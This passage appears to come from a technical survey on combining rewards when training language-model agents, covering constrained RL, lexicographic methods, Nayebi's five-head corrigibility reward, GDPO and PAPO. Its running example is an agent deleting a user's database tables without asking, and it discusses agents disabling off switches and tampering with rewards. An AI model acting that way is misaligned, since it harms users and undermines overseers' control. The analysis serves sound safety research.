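The right weight can also leave several policies tied. At λ = 0.25, always asking, never asking and asking half the time all earn 0.9 on the weighted objective, but never asking breaks the limit and always asking lowers completion more than necessary. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a more extreme case, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. With both weights below 1, the best policy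 neglects the two regions. If either weight is above 1, the agent stays in one region forever. With both weights at exactly 1, every policy earns the same weighted reward, so the reward gives no basis for choosing between them.

Adjusting the multipliers during training doesn't fully solve this. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' experiments, the policy kept switching between extremes. It met the requirements on average over time, but stopping training at any given moment could have left a developer with a policy that broke them. Agnihotri (2025) also warns in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that multiplier methods often oscillate or satisfy constraints only weakly.

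Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by giving the policy the current multipliers as an input and continuing to update them after deployment. The multipliers then record how far the agent has fallen short. A database agent built this way might skip check-ins for a while and then ask every user until it had made up the shortfall. Its average check-in rate would be correct, but it could still have deleted a user's tables while it was skipping check-ins.

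The penalty for drifting from the starting model usually prevents exact ties in language-model training. If users always approve, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting model's odds of asking by exp((0.8λ − 0.2) / β). If the starting model asks 10% of the time and β is 0.01, the trained policy asks 10% of the time at λ = 0.25, 50% at about 0.277 and 86% at 0.30. Each weight gives a single policy, but a weight that is off by a few hundredths gives a very different agent. An adjustable multiplier helps because it responds to the measured rate of asking.

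### Orderings that no single reward reproduces

An ordinary reward is a single number (*scalar*) that depends only on the current state and action (*Markovian*). In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that such a reward can rank all policies in the same order as a goal with several aims only if the goal itself ranks policies by a weighted sum of their average scores on those aims.

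This rules out lexicographic orders, except in degenerate cases such as two aims that always agree or always conflict. It also rules out ranking policies by their worst score. Maximizing one score once another passes a threshold is ruled out too, unless every policy passes the threshold or none can exceed it.

Paternain and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict this, because it concerns the value of the best policy, while Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. A single reward is enough to make one particular policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard because training rarely reaches the optimum, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters. For example, among the four rollouts at w = 0.5, A scores highest, but training still favors C over B.

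The theorem is consistent with the gates and products described earlier, because those rules turn each rollout's scores into one number and training maximizes the average of that number. A blended reward that can apply any formula to a finished rollout can therefore express much more than a weighted sum.

Skalse and Abate's second result limits how such formulas can express risk aversion, such as preferring a certain $900,000 to an even chance of $2 million, except in environments where paths branch but never rejoin. If two Markovian rewards rank all possible sequences of steps in the same order, and the discount factor (the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay) is at least 0.5, their totals can differ only by a scale factor and a constant. A step-by-step reward therefore can't reproduce the curved utility functions that economists use for risk aversion. Skalse and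 Abate consider the exception of little practical use because a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment. But a language-model agent's transcript fits the exception, because it grows with every step and never returns to an earlier state. A scorer that reads the finished transcript can therefore apply any utility curve.

A third result covers *modal* tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. The paper's example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. For any one known environment, some ordinary reward expresses the instruction, but no single reward works in all environments. A rule that the user must always be able to restore the database is similar. The same deletion is acceptable if a backup exists and unacceptable if it doesn't, so the scorer's input has to show whether there is one.

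Vamplew and colleagues also point out that no single value can represent a lexicographic order. This is true if scores can vary continuously. One policy might ask in 99.9% of the cases that need it and another in 99.8%. For any finite weight on asking, a large enough gain in completion would outweigh a small enough drop in asking. But if check-in scores for individual rollouts come in steps of 0.1 and completion runs from 0 to 1, any weight on check-ins above 10 reproduces the strict order. For the four example rollouts, any weight above 1 reproduces the strict order, which is the desired one.

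Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt almost immediately when priorities change, while one that has only seen the combined reward has to learn again. This argument doesn't depend on continuity.

### Learning in strict order

Under strict priority, even a tiny difference in the higher-priority score decides the ranking. If the check-in scorer gave A 0.89 and B 0.90, B would rank first even though both asked the same question and only A finished the task. Practical methods therefore treat scores within some tolerance of each other as tied.

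*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives two kinds of algorithm. One learns a separate prediction of future reward for each aim. At each step, it keeps the actions whose predicted reward on the top aim is within a tolerance τ of the best, then filters those by the next aim. It converges to the correct policy if the numbers of states and actions are finite, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of two actions. That gap generally can't be known in advance. For any other τ, the eventual loss on the top aim is at most τ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that allows a loss of 1, the entire range of a score between 0 and 1.

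The other kind updates the policy directly. It improves the top aim, then improves the next one while keeping the top aim within τ of the level already reached. Lagrange multipliers enforce this limit, as in Safe RLHF, so each update still uses a weighted sum, with weights that change during training. Unlike in Safe RLHF, the developer doesn't have to choose the limit, which helps if nobody knows how safe a policy can be.

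Skalse and colleagues tested the algorithms in three simulated environments with a reward and a safety cost. In a grid with unsafe squares, the value-based version was the safest method but earned no reward. The two policy-based versions were about as safe as most of the other methods and earned the most. At a traffic intersection, every method caused about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but rewards for reaching the destination still rose. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but it would be a bad way to fail at check-ins, because an agent that couldn't learn when to ask would concentrate on finishing the task.

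The theory is also less settled than these proofs suggest. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe earlier methods as heuristics without guarantees. Their reason is that the Bellman equation, the recursion behind most value learning, doesn't apply to lexicographic goals. They also found that some methods never reached the goal state.

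### Nayebi's five heads

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies strict priority to an agent that has to ask for approval. A *corrigible* agent accepts shutdown and correction without interfering, and otherwise pursues its task. In Nayebi's one-round game, the agent can disable its off switch and act, propose an action and wait, or shut itself down. Waiting is a check-in, because a human then either approves the action or turns the agent off.

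The assistant's reward has five parts, or heads, in order of priority:

| Head | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down | −1 to 1 |
| Switch access | A penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | −1 to 1 |
| Low impact | A penalty for changing a set of side measures, such as the power supply | −1 to 0 |
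| Task | Ordinary usefulness | −B to B |

The total is a weighted sum with weights α₁ to α₅, each smaller than the one before. Three further conditions, the weight gaps, enforce the priorities:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B / c) × α₅

The proof covers every case only if c is the size of the smallest possible impact penalty. If B is 1 and c is 0.5, weights of 30, 13, 12, 10 and 1 satisfy all the conditions.

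Theorem 1 shows that if the heads are exact and the assistant perfectly maximizes their weighted sum, the assistant always waits when it can, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum. The proof takes any policy that sometimes acts without approval and replaces each unapproved action with waiting. This raises the deference term by 2α₁ and lowers the other terms by at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ in total. The first weight gap makes the gain larger than the loss, so the original policy can't have been optimal. The same argument rules out lies and high-impact messages, and it doesn't depend on what the human knows or how rationally the human responds.

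However, an agent that always waits also asks when it already has permission. The deference head rewards every request for approval equally, so check-ins are guaranteed under the theorem because over-asking is optimal. The task head only affects which true, low-impact message the agent sends, based on how the human is likely to reply. Nayebi notes that a true message can still leave out crucial information. A task head that rewarded completion would favor requests worded to get a yes, such as one that didn't mention a colleague's recent use of the tables.

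### How errors weaken the guarantee

Real heads would be learned and therefore imperfect. For the one-round game, Nayebi's Theorem 2 bounds the probability that the assistant acts without approval, shuts itself down, lies or has an avoidable impact:

probability of failure ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × reward error)

Each Δ is the margin by which the weights satisfy one of the gaps. The planning error is how far the policy falls short of the best possible total, and the reward error is the largest error in the total reward over all possible histories. With the weights above, the margins are 24, 12 and 3. If planning is perfect and no head is off by more than 0.001, the total is off by at most 0.066 and the probability of failure is at most 12%. If heads can be off by 0.01, the bound on the probability of failure exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

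Theorem 3 extends the result to many rounds. The abstract describes heads learned to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes a limit on the error in every history. This condition is much harder to meet, because a head can be accurate on average but badly wrong in rare cases, such as an unusual deletion.

The theorem also requires each margin to exceed the largest loss of reward that a change in one round could cause in later rounds. According to Nayebi's appendix, suitable weights exist only if the discount factor is below c / (2 + c), which is 1/3 when c is 1, its largest possible value, and 0.2 when c is 0.5. Even at 0.3, a reward five steps away keeps only 0.24% of its value, which is far too little for an agent that works through dozens of steps. For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. But if clipping keeps each round's reward between −k and k, one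 round can gain at most 2k, while the theorem's allowance for later rounds is 2kγ / (1 − γ), which is at least 2k when the discount factor γ is 1/2 or more. Clipping every round the same way therefore can't satisfy the condition at those discount factors.

The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At a discount factor of 0.3, it is about 73,000 times as large for ten rounds as for one. Theorem 3 includes a separate but weak guarantee about gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If none of the failures above occur, the chance that this measure ever passes 0.9 in ten rounds is at most 96%.

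### Five heads in one sum

Nayebi contrasts this design with RLHF and Constitutional AI, which combine all norms into one learned number. But the five-head assistant also maximizes one number, so a single reward model that reproduced the weighted sum exactly would lead to the same behavior.

Nayebi also proves that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain kind. Each of these environments has a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any legitimate reward. An agent maximizing the five-head sum would also take that action if it replaced the sum with such a constant. The game in Theorem 1 has no such action, so the two results don't show that separate heads succeed where a single reward fails.

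The gaps between the weights protect check-ins because the task reward is bounded. Learning the heads separately also helps, because a developer can then cap the task reward, measure each head's error and choose weights that leave a margin. In a pooled reward model, nobody knows how large a gain in task completion would outweigh a skipped check-in.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to give the outcome priority. Its search agents earn up to 1 for a correct answer and up to 0.25 for finding useful documents, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. When two answers' correctness scores differ by less than 0.25, the document reward can still reverse their order.

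Large check-in weights make training less sensitive to differences in task completion. With a check-in weight of 10, the four rollouts earn 9.8, 9.2, 2.0 and 1.1, and GRPO gives advantages of about +1.07 to A, +0.92 to B, −0.88 to C and −1.11 to D. Training now reinforces B, but it reinforces A only slightly more, despite A's much higher completion score. An error of more than 0.06 in the check-in score could reverse their order.

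Direct criticism of Nayebi's framework is hard to find. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites it as an alternative to earlier models in which an agent accepts intervention only because it is uncertain about its own goals. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), Hudson argues more generally that existing work doesn't specify goals that are both corrigible and competitive with alternatives. Hudson's method removes the incentive to resist correction instead of outweighing it. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could block a correction at no cost, and pursues that predicted reward one step at a time, so blocking the correction gains it nothing.

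A similar rule for check-ins could give B the completion score that the agent would have expected without the refusal, perhaps 0.8 instead of 0.2. B would then beat C at any check-in weight above 0.25, instead of only above 1. Hudson tested the method in small grid environments and, for language models, only through instructions in the prompt, so its effect on a language model's training is unknown.

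## Separate critics and separately normalized advantages

Even if a developer keeps separate scores for completion and check-ins, converting them into advantages can erase the distinction. In GRPO, this depends on whether the rewards are added before or after normalization, and in PPO, on what the critic predicts.

### What summing first does to the update

With several rewards, plain GRPO adds up each rollout's rewards and then normalizes the totals within the group. At a check-in weight of 1, rollouts B and C in the database example both total 1.1, so both get an advantage of about +0.14, and the update encourages the careful handback and the unasked deletion equally. More generally, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that in groups of three or more, with the other rollouts fixed, a rollout's advantage depends only on the total of its rewards.

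Normalization can also erase differences between totals, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show with two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. In one group, the first rollout earns nothing and the second earns one reward, so the totals are (0, 1). In another group, the second rollout earns both rewards, and the totals are (0, 2). The gap is twice as large in the second group, but so is the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Both groups therefore get advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, and meeting both aims counts for no more than meeting one. (These figures divide by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation. The formula used for the four rollouts divides by n and would give −1 and +1.)

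Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

advantage = w₁ × normalized reward 1 + w₂ × normalized reward 2

In the (0, 1) group, one reward differs between the rollouts and contributes ±0.71, while the other is the same for both and contributes nothing. In the (0, 2) group, both rewards contribute, for a total of ±1.41. A last step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

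Normalizing each reward separately still leaves some ties. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, three rollouts earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three rollouts zero advantage. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but the second reward is 1 exactly when the first is 0, so with equal weights the two normalized rewards cancel exactly. An agent that either asks or finishes, but never both, would produce groups like this.

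Summing rewards before normalizing them also lets the reward with the widest spread dominate. In *SeGDeP* (2026), which trains a model to find the part of an image that a question refers to, the formatting reward was typically four to five times as large as the others because one reply could earn it several times. *Two is better than one* (2026) changed only the order of summing and normalizing. A small language model held its peak accuracy on math problems when each group of rewards was normalized separately, but peaked early and then declined when the rewards were summed first.

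A small reward can also dominate training if nothing else in the group varies. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on simulated household tasks with a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. All four rollouts in a group often failed the task, which left the extra reward as the main difference between them. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation then canceled the reward's weight. At weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the agents learned to predict nearly perfectly but had a success rate of 1% or less. Removing the division brought success back to the level of agents trained without the extra reward.

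A small check-in bonus could have the same effect. On tasks the agent can't do yet, whether it asked would become almost the whole training signal, which would encourage the agent to ask too often. GDPO reduces this risk because it applies the weight after normalizing, so a check-in weight of 0.1 stays at 0.1 as long as completion still varies in other groups in the batch.

### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct formatting. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the change that worked for Wang's agents. That model never learned the format, so the change doesn't work on every task.

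On math problems, one reward was for a correct answer and the other was for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME, a difficult high-school contest.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

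Brevity is much easier to learn than correctness, and with both methods the model initially learned to shorten its answers but became less accurate. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers exceeded the length limit. Adding a correctness gate, which gave the length reward only to correct answers, did help. GDPO with the gate was the only version that beat the untrained model's accuracy on AIME.

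Separate normalization therefore made the gate work better but didn't set the priority between the aims. The database agent can easily earn reward by finishing without asking. The matching design would count completion only if the agent made the necessary check-ins.

### The four rollouts as normalized advantages

The table below shows the four rollouts under separate normalization, with equal weights and without the final rescaling across the batch. In the last column, completion counts only if the check-in score is at least 0.5.

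| Rollout | Completion advantage | Check-in advantage | Sum | Sum, completion gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks, finishes | +0.72 | +1.00 | +1.72 | +2.68 |
| B: asks, hands back | −0.85 | +1.00 | +0.15 | +0.85 |
| C: doesn't ask, finishes | +1.24 | −1.00 | +0.24 | −1.76 |
| D: doesn't ask, fails | −1.11 | −1.00 | −2.11 | −1.76 |

Separate normalization breaks the tie between B and C, but it wrongly favors C. Within any one group, the combined advantage is still a weighted sum of the original scores. The completion scores have a standard deviation of 0.383 and the check-in scores 0.4, so dividing by them is equivalent to giving check-in a weight of 0.383 / 0.4, or 0.96. B beats C only if that weight is above 1. Raising the weight on the normalized check-in score to 1.05 would be enough here, but the standard deviations differ from group to group, so the effective weight does too.

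Normalizing advantages separately can help a rare good behavior become more common. If only one rollout in eight asks the user, it gets a check-in advantage of +2.65. But the other seven each get only −0.38, which a moderately good completion score can outweigh.

Normalizing within each group also removes the cost model's scale and its meaningful zero, so the advantage no longer reflects how serious a missed check-in was. If half the rollouts in a group skip a check-in, each skip gets an advantage of −1, whether the agent went on to delete a production database or rename a file. A developer who wants severity to count has to weight each task after normalizing.

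The other problem is that normalization can amplify scoring noise. Suppose four rollouts all rightly go ahead on an easy task, and the scorer rates their check-in behavior 0.90, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.90. Their normalized advantages are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0, so an error of 0.01 counts for more than deleting tables without asking does in the example. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a more general result, that the minimum error in GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. A larger constant in the denominator would help. Adding 0.1, for example, shrinks the advantages of ±1.41 to ±0.09.

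Separate normalization matters more when a Lagrange multiplier sets the weights. If training sums the rewards before normalizing them, raising one multiplier also changes the standard deviation that divides every other component. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* compared both methods on a driving benchmark. When rewards were summed first, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the model never reached that target, even as its progress along the route kept improving. With separate normalization, the model responded quickly to the multiplier. Separate normalization also raised the overall driving score from 0.743 to 0.774 on ordinary scenes and from 0.436 to 0.516 on harder ones. On grade-school math, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 73.1% to 88.7%.

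### One critic head for each reward

All of these advantages apply to whole rollouts. PPO's critic predicts future reward at every point in the transcript, so training can give the decision to ask a different advantage from the code that follows it. A multi-head critic makes a separate prediction, V, for each reward. The *temporal-difference error* for one reward at step t is:

error = reward at step t + γ × V(t + 1) − V(t)

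This measures how much the expected future total of that reward improved during the step, with γ as the discount factor. The advantage adds the errors from later steps, each multiplied by γη for every step of delay. At η = 0 only the immediate change counts, and at η = 1 a step gets credit or blame for everything that follows. Training moves each head toward its own *return target*, an estimate of the future total of that head's reward alone.

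Suppose the database agent asks the user for permission half the time and otherwise deletes the tables and finishes, and half of the users refuse when asked. Before the agent decides, the completion head predicts 0.75 and the check-in head predicts 0.5. Once the agent begins a question, the completion prediction drops to 0.5, the average of 0.8 if the user says yes and 0.2 if the user says no, and the check-in prediction rises to 0.9. The decision to ask therefore has an advantage of −0.25 for completion and +0.4 for checking in.

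At η = 0, the decision receives these amounts whatever the user replies. Under GRPO, B's score was reduced because its user said no and A's said yes. At η = 1, the completion advantage is −0.55 after a no and +0.05 after a yes, which is right on average but noisier. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, uses η = 1 and no discounting. Its critic only has to predict a rollout's final score from the part completed so far.

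The discount factor matters because a check-in reduces reward immediately, while its benefit comes later. Suppose that asking reduces reward by 0.2 now and prevents a loss of 0.5 thirty steps later. At a discount factor of 0.99, the benefit is worth 0.37 at the time of asking, so asking increases the total reward. At 0.95, it is worth 0.11, and the policy learns not to ask. With separate heads, a developer can discount rewards for speed and leave the benefits of checking in undiscounted.

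When the discount and the weights stay constant over time, separate heads add little in theory. The total for the decision to ask is −0.25 + 0.4 = 0.15, and a single accurate critic trained on the sum of the two rewards would produce the same total. Separate heads can still make the predictions easier to learn, and they become necessary if the rewards have different discounts or aren't combined as a plain sum.

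Separate reward and cost critics also suit Safe RLHF because its multiplier, λ, changes during training. A single critic trained on reward − λ × cost would have to relearn its predictions whenever λ changed. But the update is still a weighted sum of the two advantages, so a large enough reward advantage outweighs a cost advantage at any finite λ.

### Earlier work on separate value predictions

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with two heads on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. One head predicted the game score and the other predicted a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Future bonuses counted even after "game over", so that the agent wouldn't avoid risky exploration. Future score counted only until "game over", because otherwise the agent could have collected an easy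 early reward, lost on purpose and repeated the cycle.

Using a different discount for each reward also helped, because giving more weight to the distant future improved results for the game score but hurt exploration when applied to the bonus. When both rewards ended with the game and had the same discount, a single head did slightly better than two, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Separate heads would let the database agent's two rewards end at different times. The check-in head could keep counting harm after the task ends, when the colleague discovers that the tables are gone, while the completion head stops at the end of the task.

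van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, split a game's reward into simpler parts, gave each part a head, and chose the action with the highest sum of predictions. In a fruit-collecting game with ten heads, this learned much better than a standard method using the same network. The heads worked best there when they predicted what an agent moving at random would earn. In another version, each head predicted the most the agent could earn if it pursued that one reward from then on. In the database example, the completion head would then predict 1.0, from deleting without asking, and the check-in head 0.9, from asking. The total of 1.9 is more than any rollout can earn, since the best, A, gets 1.7. Such sums generally don't lead to the best policy, as van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge. PPO's heads avoid the problem because they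 all predict what the current policy will earn.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that, in image generation, a critic with a separate head for each of three rewards beat a critic with a single shared head on all three.

### PAPO and priority inversion

Separate advantages can produce the wrong update when training adds them, even if each is accurate. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) divides rewards into those for a *primary* aim, which should decide whether to encourage an output, and those for an *auxiliary* aim, which should only refine it. *Priority inversion* happens when the auxiliary advantage has the opposite sign to the primary advantage and outweighs it. If check-ins are the primary aim, this happens in rollout C. Its check-in advantage is −1 and its completion advantage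 is +1.24, so the sum of +0.24 encourages deleting without asking.

A smaller auxiliary weight makes inversions rarer. In this group, any weight below 0.81 would keep C's total negative, but the safe weight differs between groups. A hard gate prevents inversions more reliably, but PAPO criticizes hard gates for discarding information. In the gated column above, C and D both get −1.76, although C did the work competently and D botched it.

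Their method, PAPO (Primary Advantage Policy Optimization), treats agreement and conflict differently. Write P for the primary advantage, X for the auxiliary one, and α for the auxiliary weight:

combined = P + αX, if P and X have the same sign or either is zero

combined = P × (1 − tanh(α|X| / (|P| + ε))), if their signs differ

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows, so a conflicting auxiliary advantage can shrink the primary one toward zero but not past it.

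The combined advantage always keeps the sign of the primary advantage P. If P and X have the same sign, adding them can't change it. If their signs conflict, the input to tanh is positive, so tanh lies between 0 and 1 and the factor multiplying P stays positive. A rollout with a positive primary advantage therefore always ranks above one with a negative primary advantage. PAPO then normalizes the combined advantages again, but this doesn't change the ranking, because it subtracts the same number from each and divides each by the same positive number.

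With α = 1, the four rollouts come out as follows.

| Rollout | Plain sum | PAPO | PAPO, normalized again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks, finishes | +1.72 | +1.72 | +1.30 |
| B: asks, hands back | +0.15 | +0.31 | +0.27 |
| C: doesn't ask, finishes | +0.24 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| D: doesn't ask, fails | −2.11 | −2.11 | −1.50 |

This is the desired order, and training now encourages B. But it barely discourages C, because the penalty for not asking shrinks as the unauthorized work's completion score rises.

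The final normalization can even make C's advantage positive. For example, one of eight rollouts of the same task might ask and finish as in A, while five delete without asking and finish as in C, and two fail as in D. PAPO gives each of the five −0.02. The two failures pull the group's average down to −0.19, so after normalization each of the five gets +0.12 and training encourages it. The plain sum would have given +0.19, so PAPO makes little difference. PAPO's developers acknowledge that normalization can change signs, but argue that this isn't priority inversion because only the reference point has moved. If an agent rarely asks, unasked deletions still become more common, mostly replacing failed rollouts.

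A hard gate would give all seven rollouts that didn't ask the same negative advantage. This discards information about how well the agent carried out an action it shouldn't have taken, but the agent can learn to delete tables properly from rollouts where it had permission. I think discarding that information is therefore better for irreversible actions. The objection is stronger if a gate leaves training with little to learn from. On the driving benchmark, GRPO training on a score that dropped to zero after any serious violation lowered the model's score from 0.651 to 0.612.

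### PAPO with a critic

In PPO, PAPO applies the same rule at every token, using a critic with two heads, each trained on its own reward. A critic trained on the combined advantage would lose information, because many pairs of primary and auxiliary advantages give the same combined value.

For the database agent, token-level advantages limit the conflict between checking in and completing the task to the steps where it arises. The decision to ask had a check-in advantage of +0.4 and a completion advantage of −0.25, which PAPO combines into +0.18. If every user refused, the completion advantage would fall to −0.4 and a plain sum of the two would be zero, but PAPO would still give +0.10. Once the agent has permission, its check-in advantage should be close to zero, so training can mainly improve how well it does the work.

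However, the rule works poorly when the check-in advantage is close to zero. With a completion advantage of +0.5, the result is +0.5 if the check-in advantage is exactly 0, but almost 0 if it is −0.01. Small random errors in the check-in head would therefore remove about half of the completion signal from routine steps. Treating small check-in advantages as zero would avoid this, much as practical lexicographic methods treat nearly equal scores as tied.

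*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) also uses a multi-head critic but enforces priority one step later, on the gradients. For each reward, it computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's weights. When two gradients conflict, it removes only the part of the lower-priority one that opposes the higher-priority one.

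### How well PAPO works

The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B on math and tool use, with correctness as the primary aim in both. The auxiliary aim was to stay within 8,000 tokens on math and to make few calls on tool use. An ablation added the multi-head critic and PAPO's rule to PPO one at a time.

| Measure | Untrained model | PPO | PPO, multi-head critic | PPO, multi-head critic and PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
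| Math accuracy | 57.6% | 54.5% | 55.7% | 61.1% |
| Math answers within length limit | 64.1% | 83.6% | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| Tool-use accuracy | 84.19% | 86.25% | 86.84% | 88.25% |
| Tool calls per question | 1.40 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

Most of the gain came from the rule. The critic alone added 1.2 points on math, which still left the model less accurate than before training. On tool use it added 0.6 points, or about 16 of the 2,700 test questions. This fits the earlier observation that separate heads make little difference when training simply adds their advantages.

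The GRPO versions had the same pattern. In the main tests, average math accuracy was 51.0% with GRPO, 50.9% with GDPO and 59.9% with PAPO. Tool-use accuracy was 87.70%, 86.85% and 89.93%, respectively. Separate normalization did not improve accuracy in these tests, in contrast to Liu and colleagues' results.

The tool-use test most resembles an agent deciding whether to ask. Its easy questions often need no tool, while its hard ones often do. On the hard questions, PPO cut the average number of calls from 1.47 to 0.73, and 77.78% of answers were correct. With PAPO, the average was 0.96 calls, and 79.56% of answers were correct. But the primary reward already favors useful tool calls because they make a correct answer more likely. It favors clarifying questions for the same reason, but not requests for permission, which PAPO would preserve only if checking in were itself the primary aim.

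A further test did make safety the primary aim, with helpfulness as the auxiliary one, in models that take both images and text. Yuan and colleagues kept the training setup of Safe RLHF-V, a version of Safe RLHF for such models, but replaced its Lagrange multiplier with PAPO's rule. They report that safety improved on both models they trained while helpfulness remained strong. Unlike a multiplier, PAPO has no limit at which the pressure for safety eases, so α alone determines how much helpfulness can reduce that pressure.

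None of these tasks measured whether an agent checks in with users. The safety test scored replies to prompts, where the model can always refuse and loses little by refusing, but the database agent has to decide partway through its work whether to stop and ask.

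## What training experiments show about agents that ask

Several research groups have trained agents to ask users questions and compared different rewards for doing so. Most of these experiments add or remove a reward for asking, so they test whether to reward questions at all and provide much less evidence on how to combine that reward with the completion reward. Nearly all the questions are requests for missing information, which helps the agent finish the task, so the results apply only partly to requests for permission.

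### A reward for questions that are easy to answer

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters, on two kinds of task. In one, the agent reads a bug report from SWE-Bench, a collection of real software issues, and names the functions that need changing. In the other, it answers research questions from BrowseComp-Plus that require many searches. A language model rewrote the precise task descriptions as vague ones. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, played a user who was given the precise version and could answer questions about it. Each simulated user also had a preference about how the agent should ask, such as one question at a time or multiple choice only.

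Their method is called PPP, for productivity, proactivity and personalization, and its reward is the sum of three terms:

- a completion score between 0 and 1
- the question term described earlier (+0.05 if all questions are easy, −0.5 for each that needs research), which also subtracts 0.1 for each one the user couldn't answer
- a preference term, which adds 0.05 if the agent followed the user's preference and subtracts points for violations

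In the evaluation, a session gets a proactivity score of 1 if it required little effort from the user throughout, and 0 otherwise. A single question that the user has to research makes the score 0, as does a wrong solution to a vague request if the agent asked nothing. A correct solution without any questions apparently scores 1, so the score doesn't measure how often the agent asks. The table shows average scores for vague requests, on a scale of 0 to 100.

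| Reward used in training | SWE-Bench, completion | SWE-Bench, proactivity | BrowseComp-Plus, completion | BrowseComp-Plus, proactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.59 | 43.70 | 18.20 | 37.60 |
| Completion only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 25.45 | 39.60 |
| Completion and preferences | 53.35 | 37.75 | 23.00 | 44.79 |
| Completion and questions | 55.48 | 87.15 | 26.60 | 47.42 |
| All three | 56.26 | 75.55 | 26.63 | 47.69 |

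Training on completion alone hardly changed proactivity on SWE-Bench and slightly raised it on BrowseComp-Plus. These results show less harm than one might expect if completion rewards erode good questioning. But the proactivity score can hide two opposite trends, because an agent that solves more tasks has fewer silent failures even if its questions burden users more.

The effect of the question term is clearest in the second and fourth rows, which differ only in that term. It added 45 points to proactivity on SWE-Bench and 8 on BrowseComp-Plus, and changed completion by little more than a point in either direction. When the reward already included preferences, the question term added 38 points on SWE-Bench but only 3 on BrowseComp-Plus. So on tasks where good questions help, rewarding them barely reduced completion, but the gain in proactivity varied a lot between tasks.

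In a preliminary test without penalties or bonuses, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, of which 2.39 were good. Penalties alone cut this to 0.81 questions, of which 0.72 were good. They removed almost all the bad questions, but also 70% of the good ones. Adding the bonus raised the number of good questions to 1.02.

After training with all three terms, the agent asked at least one question on every vague SWE-Bench task, up from half, and still rarely asked on precise ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that it learned to recognize ambiguity. But the vague descriptions averaged 11 words and the precise ones 194, so an agent could tell them apart by length. Ordinary requests, which can be long and still leave out one crucial fact, would be a harder test.

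### An unannounced gate in the PPP formula

Sun and colleagues describe their reward as a plain sum, but their advantage formula first clips each rollout's total to between 0 and 1. If the code matches the printed formula, the clip works as a gate. An agent that fails completely after asking the user to research two things totals −1, which the clip raises to 0. An agent that fails without asking anything also gets 0, so the difference between them has no effect on training. A perfect completion score is already 1, so the bonuses add nothing to it.

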